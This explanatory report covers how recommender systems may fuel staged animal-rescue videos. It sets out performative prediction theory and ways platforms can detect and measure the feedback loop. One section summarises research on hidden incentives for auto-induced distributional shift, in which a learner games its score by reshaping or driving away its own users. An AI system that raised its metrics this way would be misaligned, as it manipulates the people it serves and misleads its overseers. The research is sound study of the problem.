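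Education can reach people before they see a video. World Animal Protection's *Are Animal Rescues You See Online Real?* encourages the public to use the A.R.C. test for fake rescues. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether learning the test makes people better at spotting fakes or just more suspicious of all rescues. Creators can also read the list of warning signs and avoid them.

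Showing people more animals is unlikely to be enough to make them bring up conservation. Fifteen celebrities sent fans to the loris video, and 252 comments mentioned these celebrities, but only about five of those comments mentioned conservation or the law. Those few were all responses to the one celebrity who had linked to conservation material. Similarly, research summarised in Faunalytics' *Do Wild Animal Videos Drive Meaningful Conservation Action?* found that calls to action were more likely under videos about conservation than under videos that just showed beautiful wildlife.

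Even a successful campaign might not reduce a creator's income by much. If a tenth of viewers learned to recognise staged rescues and stopped watching them, a creator paid by the view would lose roughly a tenth of their income, or less if the recommender system found replacement viewers. Most viewers spend about a minute on a video and have little reason to check whether it is real.

Educating donors is more promising than educating ordinary viewers. There are far fewer donors, each one matters more to the creator, and they have a reason to check before sending money. If the shelter owner in Mityana was telling the truth about why creators stopped cutting dogs, a small number of well-informed donors had an effect that millions of ordinary viewers probably couldn't have had.

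## What happens when the system learns from a world it has changed?

If earlier versions of a recommender system affected what people watched and what creators uploaded, the logs that engineers use to retrain it record behavior that the system helped to shape. Most machine learning theory assumes instead that data come from a fixed source. That assumption is reasonable for a program that learns to tell cats from dogs, because its predictions don't change what the animals look like.

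### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens without that assumption. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects an applicant to default on a loan may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, that recommendations can work the same way. If a system expects someone to like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. Other predictions make themselves wrong. When a navigation app reports light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

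In the mathematics, θ stands for a model's settings and z for one piece of data, such as a viewer, a video and whether the viewer finished it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z. Four definitions build on these:

- The **distribution map** D(θ) gives the data that will arise if the company deploys model θ. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ.
- The **performative risk** is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces: PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ).
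- A **stable point** θₛ is a model that no other model beats on the data θₛ produces: θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₛ). Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
- An **optimal point** θₒ has the lowest performative risk of all: θₒ minimises PR(θ).

Engineers can check for stability by holding the data fixed and trying other models on them. Checking for optimality is harder, because each alternative model would have produced different data.

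An example with invented numbers, based on a formula from Perdomo and colleagues, shows the difference. Suppose viewers would finish 70% of rescue videos and 30% of cooking videos if predictions had no effect. But the system places videos according to its predictions, and each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% moves the true completion rate a fifth of a point in the same direction.

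A new model predicts a 50% chance that a viewer will finish any given video, but in the logs viewers finish 70% of rescue videos. Engineers retrain the model to predict 70% for them. The higher prediction gives those videos better placement, which raises the completion rate to 74%, so the next version predicts 74%. With further retraining, the prediction and the completion rate both settle at 75%, the stable point.

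The optimal model predicts a completion rate of 83.3%, but the actual rate is 76.7%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated prediction has made viewers' behaviour more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to learning, and it needn't benefit viewers. Researchers can try to measure how far a platform can steer people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call its performative power.

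### Where retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point under conditions they express with three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit;
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change;
- γ says how sharply the loss must curve upwards around its lowest point.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, meaning the data doesn't respond too strongly to the model, given the shape of the loss. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

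When any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts. If a navigation app worked this way, its forecast of a jam would lead drivers to avoid the road and leave it clear. Retrained on that data, the app would forecast a clear road and draw enough drivers to cause a jam. Retraining on the latest data each time would keep the forecast switching forever.

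A newer paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), is more reassuring. It notes that a single stable model may not exist, or may be computationally intractable to find, but proves that a random mixture of models avoids this problem however people respond to the predictions. The company keeps every version it has trained and picks among them at random. On average, no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The proof requires a "no regret" training method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the traffic example, training on the whole history instead of the latest round is enough, and the forecast soon hovers around one half.

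Farina and Perdomo think this helps explain why common training methods don't usually produce runaway feedback loops. But their guarantees for these methods assume well-behaved (convex) losses, which the large neural networks in commercial systems generally don't have. "Runaway" here also means only that engineers keep retraining the model because its own effects keep making it out of date. A model could stabilize while creators went on staging rescues.

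Some changes in the data don't come from the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to a world that also changes for other reasons. Staged rescues surely fit this description, given the spread of cheap cameras and online payments.

### Accurate about a worse world

The data a company collects at a stable point give it no reason to doubt its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. A much better model may exist, but the evidence for it would appear only after someone deployed it.

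*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows with a simple example that the stable point can even be the worst choice available. With numbers filled in, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the data it produces equal 0.75θ, and its loss is θ²/2 − θ × data, where lower is better.

Suppose a company starts with θ = 1. The data are then 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. On those data, a model with θ = 0.75 would have a lower loss, −0.28, so the engineers switch to it. But the switch changes the data, and the new model's loss is −0.14. The same thing happens in every later round until θ reaches 0, where the loss is 0, higher than for any other model they could have chosen. Each update looked like an improvement on the data the engineers had when they tested it.

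All these failures are judged by the model's own standard, which doesn't account for harm to the animal in a staged rescue. If the loss measures errors in predicting engagement, even an optimal model could produce a feed full of staged rescues, and comparing its predictions with users' behaviour would not reveal the problem.

Other work has found harms at stable points too. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that stable models can cause severe polarisation and much larger losses for some groups than for others, and that common fairness fixes can fail or upset the stability. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) observe that designers often treat both viewers' preferences and the catalogue of content as static. In their model, creators adapt to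 whoever watches them, and a system that gives viewers what is closest to their opinions drives creators into clusters. The model is about opinions, not cruelty, but it does include the recommender's effect on the catalogue.

### When changing the audience pays

A learner may also score better by making its own task easier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A news recommender judged on accuracy could raise its score by predicting its readers better, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Its makers presumably want better predictions, but the accuracy score rewards either. This matters even if the software doesn't plan anything, as long as training favours whatever raises the score.

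Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, usually because the learner is trained only on immediate results. They built two tiny tasks, which they call unit tests, to find out whether the incentive stays hidden.

In one test, a learner must predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The learner fails if it accepts a worse score now to make a later prediction easier.

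In the other test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. If it mostly cooperates, the later reward has influenced it.

Ordinary training methods passed both tests, but many learners failed after the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The copying favours any learner with a high score, including one whose earlier moves made its later task easier. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the game in three of five runs even without population-based training.

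Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where showing readers a topic made them more interested in it, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 paired runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Only learners that were more than 60% accurate caused this extra change. Less accurate learners caused less change than those trained in the ordinary way.

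The researchers also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from their own earlier actions. In the unit tests, it brought bad behaviour close to normal levels, except in some small populations that still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

The researchers built some shift into the simulation. They showed that changing the training method can increase it even when the objective stays the same. Something similar could happen at a company that runs several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

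Such a contest is also less likely to select for changes in what creators make, because competing versions on one platform usually draw on the same pool of uploads. If one version encouraged staged rescues, the others could recommend those videos too, so that version would gain no advantage and the comparison would not show the effect.

### From 1% to more than half in seven rounds

The loop through creators can run without any hidden incentive, and even without retraining. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 rescue videos are staged. Every video gets the same number of trial showings, and a staged one earns twice as much engagement per showing as a genuine one. The system then gives each kind of video exposure in proportion to the engagement it earned. Creators copy what they see, so the next round's uploads have the same mix as this round's exposure.

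The odds, meaning the number of staged videos for each genuine one, start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Staged videos get twice the engagement, so the odds become 2 to 99 in exposure, and copying makes them 2 to 99 in the next round's uploads. They double again in every round.

| Round | Odds of staged to genuine | Staged share of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% |
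| 2 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16 to 99 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24.4% |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39.3% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56.4% |

In the first few rounds, someone who checked a hundred videos might easily miss the trend. No viewer's taste has changed by the end, and the system has made no mistakes. Its estimate that staged videos earn twice the engagement is as correct in round seven as it was at the start, so retraining would not change it. This example goes slightly beyond the basic theory of Perdomo and colleagues, in which deploying the same model always produces the same data. Here the data also depend on earlier rounds, a case that Farina and Perdomo cover in an extension.

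Suppose moderators remove half the staged uploads in every round, before the trial showings. Ranking doubles the odds and removal halves them, so the share stays at 1%. If moderators start when the share is 24%, it stays at 24%. More generally, if staged videos earn k times the engagement and moderators remove a fraction r of them, each round multiplies the odds by k(1 − r).

Small differences in r therefore matter a lot. If moderators remove 40%, the share still passes half, but in 26 rounds instead of seven. If they remove 60%, the odds fall by roughly half every three rounds. A single purge of half the staged videos delays the growth by exactly one round. Removing videos only after they have had their full exposure has no effect in this model, because creators have already seen what did well.

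Real growth would almost certainly be slower and stop sooner. Viewers would tire of the format, many creators would refuse to copy it, and competition among staged videos would reduce what each one earned. Nobody knows how long a "round" lasts. The example shows how quickly a modest advantage could compound if nothing checked it, but it can't be used to forecast how many staged rescues there will be.

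### The sleep reminders that kept people up

Evidence of this kind of feedback on a real platform is rare, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a recommender seems to have learned from a disturbance it had caused. The experiment ran on one of China's biggest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 recommended videos and spends 1.8 hours on the app each day.

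The platform wanted to discourage late-night viewing, or to be seen to. It had 28 celebrities record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after one of the clips had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the other 90%.

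The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on people who received one because of the boost must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that effect at about 93% for late-night use and 13.5% for overall use.

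Overall use also stayed roughly 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, though some of these weekly estimates were only marginally significant. After that, the difference was too small to detect. Late-night use was 6.9% higher in the first week and still 3.6% higher in the eighth.

Several checks suggest that the boost was responsible. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no change in use. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed doesn't control, didn't change either. Among people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before, the treatment group had slightly less late-night use, a faint sign that the reminders worked as intended.

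Luo and colleagues attribute the result to "forced exploration". A recommender learns little about videos it rarely shows. If it underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it shows them few celebrity videos and so collects little data that could correct the estimate. De Pasquale and colleagues call the general problem exposure bias, because a lack of clicks may mean only that the person never saw the item.

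Luo and colleagues add an "inaction zone", a range within which new evidence is too weak to make the system change its policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system estimates someone's interest in celebrities at 0.5 when it is really 0.9, and changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than 0.1. Ordinary viewing moves the estimate to 0.54, so the feed stays the same. A boosted clip produces better evidence and moves the estimate to 0.7, so the feed changes, and the new estimate remains after the boost ends.

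The changes in the feeds partly fit this account. Across 38 categories of content, those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the experiment gained the most in recommendations. Games, for example, gained almost 4% on their previous share, while books lost more than 2%. Luo and colleagues also expected the system to learn most about people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates were highest for that group, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

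People became more likely to watch recommended videos about celebrities and related entertainment, but also those in almost every other category, with no clear link to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think this points to better matching of videos to people. Another possible explanation is that the clips acted as advertising, making people keener on celebrities and related entertainment, and the recommender simply followed. Luo and colleagues argue that persuasion by the clips wouldn't have changed so many parts of the feed, and that novelty would have worn off sooner.

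A friendly message from a celebrity may have made people fonder of the platform as a whole. The lack of any change in live-stream viewing counts against this, but not decisively. Or the clips may have got people into the habit of staying up, and the feed changed because people watch different things at 3 a.m. Celebrity entertainment itself also gained much less than games, only 1.5% on its previous share during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the main explanation.

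The experiment is strong evidence that the boost increased use, but weaker evidence that the recommender's learning was the reason, because the platform randomised only who got the boost. It could have separated the boost's direct effect from the effect of the learning by stopping the recommender from learning from the responses of a random half of the treated users. The result also needs repeating elsewhere, because it is surprising that a single extra clip would nearly double someone's late-night use.

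The experiment shows the loop through viewers but not the one through creators. Luo and colleagues measured what people watched and what the system recommended to them. The platform commissioned the celebrity clips itself, and the researchers don't report whether other creators started making more videos about celebrities, games or anything else.

It does suggest a risk for campaigns against staged rescues. If a platform promoted a warning that included clips of puppies in drains, and people watched it to the end, the recommender might treat that as interest in rescue videos and show those viewers more of them, including staged ones. Nobody appears to have tested this. Luo and colleagues also leave open whether demoting harmful content, rather than promoting a well-meant message, would have similar side effects.

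## How can the loop be detected and measured in a running system?

Platforms usually test a new ranking system with an A/B test, in which they use it for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. This can miss most of the feedback loop through creators, because both groups draw on the same pool of videos.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staged rescues make up 1.0% of what users see. A platform tests a new ranker on 10% of users, and those users' exposure rises to 1.2%, so the platform estimates the effect at 0.2 percentage points. Creators hardly respond during the test, because 90% of their audience still gets the old ranking. Once every user has the new ranker, staging pays better and the supply of staged videos doubles. Exposure reaches 2.4%, a rise of 1.4 points, which is seven times the estimate.

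Running the test for longer wouldn't help much. If creators uploaded 10% more staged videos while it ran, the two groups would see 1.1% and 1.32%, and the gap would still be only 0.22 percentage points.

According to *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, by Hron, Krauth and colleagues, tests of this kind reveal little about creators because creators take time to adapt, and because a platform can't easily put them into separate groups without cutting each group off from part of the audience.

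### Experiments on creators and on whole markets

A platform can randomise creators instead of viewers, but creators compete for the same places in the feed, so a change that helps one group takes views from the other. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, measured this on Weixin Channels, a short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. They applied a new algorithm for promoted videos to half the creators. Those creators' videos got 56% of the showings, 27% more than the other half's. The creators couldn't all have gained this much if the platform had given everyone the new algorithm, because the number of places in the feed is limited.

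To find out what a full launch would do, the researchers also set up two sealed markets, one using the new algorithm and the other using the old one. Viewers saw only videos by creators in their own market. The experiment covered about a million videos over eight days. On one measure of viewer engagement, the creator test showed a significant improvement but the sealed markets showed a significant decline, so a company relying on the creator test could have launched the worse algorithm. Zhan and colleagues corrected the creator test by modelling which video the algorithm would choose from each set of candidates, and their corrected estimates were close to the sealed-market results.

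Sealed markets can also show how a ranking change affects the supply of videos, since each creator works under only one set of rules. In *Creator-Side Recommender System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used them on the video platform Kwai to test software that looks for 200 suitable viewers for each new video. The number of creators uploading each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher at the end of the 21-day test. This is direct evidence that changing who sees videos can increase production, with no change in pay. The test doesn't show whether creators changed what they filmed, but a platform could use the same design to count staged rescues in each market.

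Three weeks may be too short for that, because a creator has to notice what does well, copy it and see whether the copy does well too. An experiment in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) split users and content in the same way and followed the content for three months, which seems a more realistic minimum.

Sealed markets have drawbacks, though. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain why Pinterest, an image-sharing platform with over half a billion users, decided against them. The company would have had to divide images, videos and products consistently across its home feed, related items and search. Users also behave differently when they have only a fraction of the usual content to choose from, and restricting content this way limits how many experiments can run at once. A small market may also understate the harm, because a creator who can reach only 5%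 of viewers has much less to gain from a hit and so less reason to stage a rescue.

Countries are already partly separate markets, but changing recommendations in some may still affect others. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, analysed a test on a large recommender system that promoted recent uploads in some countries but not others. Viewing of recent uploads also rose in the untreated countries, and rose more in those whose users had similar tastes to users in the treated countries. This is probably because the system learned from all users' behaviour together, so behaviour in one country affected recommendations in another. Brennan and colleagues caution that this part of their analysis is a before-and-after comparison and not fully rigorous.

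They also simulated three ways to reduce the leak. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data gives it less data to learn from. Dividing the videos as well removed the most bias in their main comparison, but it leaves users with less choice. Assigning whole clusters of similar users avoids both problems but gives less precise results.

For staged rescues, a country test should group creators by where their viewers are. A creator in Mityana whose donors live in Britain will respond to what British users see, whatever happens to the ranking in Uganda.

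### Groups held back for years

A holdback is a small group of users who keep the old system long after everyone else has changed. Twitter began one in June 2016, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021). Twitter randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a feed without algorithmic ranking and 4% to a comparison group with it. Each account kept its assignment for as long as it existed.

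A long holdback can detect slow changes in what the system learns about viewers, like the ones Luo and colleagues found after the sleep reminders. But it shares a weakness with an ordinary A/B test, because the people held back still watch what creators make for everyone else. In the opening example, the supply of staged videos doubled after the launch, so users held back on the old ranker would see 2.0% staged videos instead of 1.0%, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. The holdback would measure an effect of 0.4 percentage points, when the true effect is 1.4.

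Pinterest uses a holdback that could be adapted to measure supply. One group of users gets only content created before the experiment started. The other also gets new content, and Pinterest randomly removes an equal amount from that group's pool so that both pools stay the same size. Gudmundsson and colleagues use this to measure the value of new content to users, but a platform could compare the share of staged rescues each group sees. In the opening example, staged rescues would make up 1.2% of what users see with the new ranker and only the old videos, and 2.4% for those who also get new uploads. The difference would come from what creators had made since the launch.

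A holdback of this kind would not show why they had made it. A new donation app or cheaper phones could also have increased the supply, and the holdback can't separate their effects from those of the ranking.

### Changes that reach some places first

Platforms often launch a new ranking rule or bonus in a few countries before the rest, and researchers can use the delay as a natural experiment. Suppose a platform starts paying a bonus for short videos in country A in March and in country B in September. Between February and August, staged rescues rise from 10 to 16 per 1,000 rescue uploads in A, and from 10 to 12 in B. If A would otherwise have changed as B did, the bonus accounts for four of the six extra staged rescues per 1,000 uploads in A.

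That assumption often fails. A company may choose country A because its creators are already growing quickly, which would make the bonus look more powerful than it is. Creators in country B may also copy videos from A, or start early because they have heard the bonus is coming, which would make the bonus look weaker than it is. Researchers can check whether the two countries followed similar trends in the year before the launch, and whether the method also shows an "effect" on videos that the bonus shouldn't affect, such as cooking videos.

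A platform can remove the first problem by launching a rule country by country in random order. This adds very little work if the launch was going to be gradual anyway, and it may be the easiest way to get good evidence on whether the rule causes staging.

### What creators upload

All of these comparisons require a count of staged rescues among new uploads. No one can watch every upload, so a platform would train a classifier (software that sorts videos into categories) and have people check a sample of its decisions.

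The classifier has to stay the same for the whole comparison. If engineers improve it in June, it will find more staged rescues in July even if creators' behavior hasn't changed. The count should also include videos that moderators later remove. Otherwise an increase in moderation will look like a decrease in staging, which is a problem with campaign groups' counts.

A fixed classifier also goes out of date. Suppose it catches 80% of staged rescues in the first year, when most involve snakes. By the second year creators have switched to puppies in drains, and it catches 40%. If the true number doubles from 100 to 200, the classifier finds 80 in both years. To notice the drop in its catch rate, reviewers must check a random sample of the rescue videos it passed as genuine, as well as those it flagged. If it is missing more, engineers can build a new version and run it on the stored uploads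 from both years.

### Sampling what people see

Uploads show what creators make, and views show how much of it reaches people. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures prevalence by views. For a given day:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

Pinterest estimates prevalence from a daily random sample, which a language model labels using instructions that specialists have reviewed. Because violations are rare, the company samples suspicious and widely seen items more often to find more of them, then weights those items less to compensate. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. Pinterest has done this for over a year. Its prevalence figures correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting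 reports would be a poor substitute.

Measuring rare content requires very large samples. If reviewers find 12 staged rescues in a simple random sample of 10,000 views, the estimated share is 0.12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.21%. A platform would need to sample about 235,000 views before a rise from 0.12% to 0.15%, and as many after it, to have a four in five chance of detecting the change.

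Facebook's staff faced even rarer violations. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) write that reviewers could go many days without finding one, and suggest reporting the upper end of the plausible range for prevalence. For example, if reviewers found no staged rescues in 10,000 views, the prevalence could still be almost 0.04%.

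Sampling only views of rescue videos, which are fairly easy to recognise, takes much less work than sampling all views. If rescue videos make up 1% of all views, a prevalence of 0.12% means that 12% of rescue views are of staged videos. Detecting the same proportional rise, from 12% to 15%, would then take about 2,000 views in each period.

False alarms are a harder problem than sample size. Dobi and colleagues point out that when only 0.1% of views are of violating content, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest makes about half of all detections false. The warning signs for staged rescues had the same problem, and it also distorts estimates of prevalence. In the example above, reviewers who catch 90% of staged rescues but wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones would report a prevalence of about 0.20% instead of 0.12%.

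If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for this:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (share caught − false positive rate)

Here it gives (0.196% − 0.088%) ÷ (90% − 0.088%), or 0.12%. Pinterest estimates its model's error rates by comparing the model's labels with those of human specialists. For staged rescues, specialists who see only the video may also be wrong, so the platform also needs some videos that it already knows to be staged or genuine.

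### Accounts run by software

Outside researchers can't sample real users' views, but they can create accounts, have software scroll through the feed, and record what the platform recommends. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) reports one such audit. For most accounts, a language model classed fewer than 10% of the videos shown during ordinary scrolling as harmful, but for two of the youth accounts the share was about 14% and 25%. When the accounts searched for terms related to harm, it was about 28% for both adult and youth accounts.

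The model judged each video only by its written description. This method wouldn't work for staged rescues, because their descriptions claim that someone saved an animal. Results also varied widely between accounts, so a few accounts can't show what users in general see.

Automated accounts are better at showing how the system responds to particular behaviour. Researchers could set up a hundred identical accounts, have half of them watch rescue videos to the end and the other half skip them, and compare how many staged rescues each half is shown over the next two weeks. This would measure how much watching rescue videos increases recommendations of staged ones, but not whether creators notice or respond.

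### How much power a platform has over creators

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a way to put a number on a platform's influence. Let z(u) describe what creator u makes now, and z_f(u) what the same creator would make if the platform took action f, such as changing a weight in the ranking formula. Then:

performative power = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

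Nobody can try every action, but the effect of any single action gives a minimum for the platform's power over staging. Suppose z is the share of a creator's rescue videos that are staged. The platform raises the weight on comments, and in response, 50 of 1,000 rescue creators go from staging none of their videos to staging a fifth of them, while the rest don't change. The average change is 0.2 × 50 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, so the platform's power is at least 0.01.

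This measures influence, not harm. If 50 creators started staging videos and 50 others stopped, the average change would double even though the number of staged videos stayed the same. A platform that could end staging by changing one weight would also have high performative power, which is a reason to expect more of the platform.

In the paper's theory, participants adapt to a company only as far as its service is worth more to them than their best alternative, so alternatives reduce its power. If that holds for rescue videos, a platform has less influence over creators who can earn nearly as much on a rival platform. Measuring one platform's power could then understate the combined effect of several platforms that reward the same thing.

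Hardt and colleagues also show how to estimate a platform's power over viewers from existing studies of display position. If swapping the top two items in a feed changes what people watch, the size of that change gives a minimum for that power. The method assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect another. Creators compete with and copy each other, so measuring the platform's power over them requires one of the experiments described above.

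### Simulating creators before a launch

Every method described so far detects harm after it has begun. Hron and colleagues propose auditing a recommender system before launch, using a model they call an exposure game. In the model, the trained system and the set of users stay fixed while simulated creators adjust their content until none of them can gain views by small changes.

An item's score again depends on how well its list of numbers matches the user's, and the chance that a user sees item i is:

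chance of i = exp(score of i ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ τ) over all items

The temperature, τ, controls how evenly the system spreads its recommendations. If two videos score 1.0 and 0.8, the system shows the higher-scoring one 55% of the time when τ is 1, and 88% of the time when τ is 0.1.

Hron and colleagues ran the audit on recommender systems trained on music data from 13,698 people and on the same film ratings from 943 people that Acharya and colleagues used. As in Acharya and colleagues' results, the simulated creators crowded together at a high temperature, when recommendations were more random, and spread out into niches at a low temperature. Describing each user with 50 numbers instead of three also led the simulated creators to aim their films more narrowly at men or women.

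To audit for staged rescues, a platform could place known examples among the simulated items and check whether a new ranker draws creators towards them. This would work only if staged rescues differ from genuine ones in the system's numbers, and they may not. Like the models discussed earlier, the exposure game assumes that creators know how the ranking works and leaves out their scruples. It also treats all content as equally easy to make, so it doesn't account for how easy it is to stage a rescue. Nobody has checked its predictions against what real creators did after a launch, so for now it is better suited to comparing two rankers than to forecasting how many animals either would harm.

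### What footage can't settle

Even a perfect count of staged videos would not show how many animals were injured. One creator might put a calm, healthy dog in a shallow ditch for two minutes, while another's video might show the one attempt in five that an animal survived, and the two videos could look much alike. In a real emergency the injury may be visible, but the video rarely shows the cause. Russet's video did not, and even the vet who operated on him could say only that an accident was unlikely.

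Better evidence comes from people who can examine the animal or the place:

- Vets can tell old injuries from new ones, and whether a fracture fits the story in the caption. They see only the animals that someone brings to them.
- Police can seize phones with unedited footage and payment records, which may show what the creator intended. But the number of cases depends on how hard they look, and in Mityana they raided two shelters six days after a documentary.
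- Local animal groups can find the filming location and recognise the same dog in several accounts' videos. Some also raise money from these cases, so it helps to have a second group confirm what they report.

A public record could bring such cases together. In July 2026, *The Animal AI Incident Observatory* (Sims, 2026) announced a database of harm that AI systems cause to animals. Software will search news reports, official filings and research papers for incidents, and a person will review each one before publication. The announcement gives examples of self-driving cars hitting animals, unsafe smart-home systems, and robots that disturb nesting or migration. It doesn't mention staged rescues, and in August Sims wrote that the clearest incidents so far were vehicle collisions. The observatory would have to decide whether to count an animal as harmed by AI when a person hurt it to gain a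 higher ranking.

A collection of incidents cannot give a rate, because it includes only the cases that someone noticed and reported. Sims raises a similar problem for collisions, where a reliable total to compare them with is hard to find. But a few dozen confirmed cases would still be very useful to a platform, which needs videos with a known story to estimate its reviewers' errors. The platform could also look up how viewers found each video and what its creator had posted before. If most viewers and donors came through recommendations, and the creator's honest videos had failed first, that would be much better evidence about ranking than anything now public.

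### What outsiders can obtain

Only a platform can experiment with its ranking, keep a holdout group of users or take a true random sample of views. Outsiders can run automated accounts, simulate creators and gather evidence on the ground. They can also study staggered launches if they can get the launch dates and a reliable record of uploads.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to access some of the data held by very large platforms. The right to publicly available data has applied since 2023, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). The rules on non-public data followed in July 2025, and the portal for requesting it opened that October. Applicants go through national regulators, who arrange independent vetting. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that applicants must disclose their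 funding and conflicts of interest and explain how they will handle the data.

In practice, platforms have delayed or refused requests for public data, according to evaluations cited in *Puppets or partners?*. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that some refuse on the grounds that a project doesn't exclusively study "systemic risks" within the EU. Platforms could raise this objection to a study of dogs in Uganda, though researchers might answer it by focusing on fraud against European donors. The law also doesn't define "publicly accessible", so platforms decide which accounts, formats and older posts to include, and researchers may get different data from what users see.

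Researchers who want non-public data have to say precisely what they need, often without knowing what exists. For staged rescues, a good request would cover all rescue uploads over two years (including removed ones), the number of views each got from recommendations, and the dates of major changes to ranking and pay in each country. That would be enough for a study of staggered launches. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them run experiments on the ranking.

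In the EU, platforms also have to publish their reasons for removing content, but these records are a poor guide to cruelty. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) notes that platforms label more than 99% of the content as a breach of their own terms rather than as illegal, because they don't have to assess its legality. Counting only the content labelled illegal would therefore miss nearly all removals.

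### A monitoring plan

A platform could combine these methods at moderate cost. Before a major change to ranking or pay, it would simulate creators' responses and write down how much staging it expects. It would then introduce the change country by country, in random order, over at least three months, and keep some users on older content, as Pinterest does.

After the launch, it would track the growth factor k(1 − r) from the earlier seven-round example, with k measured in views per upload and r counting only removals made before a video spreads. If staged videos get 1.8 times the views of genuine ones and moderators remove 30%, the factor is 1.26, and staging should grow. Moderators would have to remove more than 44% to bring the factor below 1. This model is very simple, but tracking the factor may provide a warning before the counts have risen much.

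The thresholds below are starting points, which a platform should adjust once it knows how much its own figures normally vary.

| Signal | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Staged share of rescue views, from 2,000 sampled each week | A quarter above the average of the previous eight weeks | The analyst on call has specialists recheck the sample within two days. If the rise is real, the head of ranking reverses the latest relevant change. |
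| Staged share of new rescue uploads, each month | A quarter above the level before launch, two months running | The heads of ranking and payments stop the launch from reaching more countries and compare those with and without the change. |
| Growth factor k(1 − r), each month | Above 1 | The head of moderation adds checks before new rescue videos spread, and the head of ranking limits the reach of suspect ones. |
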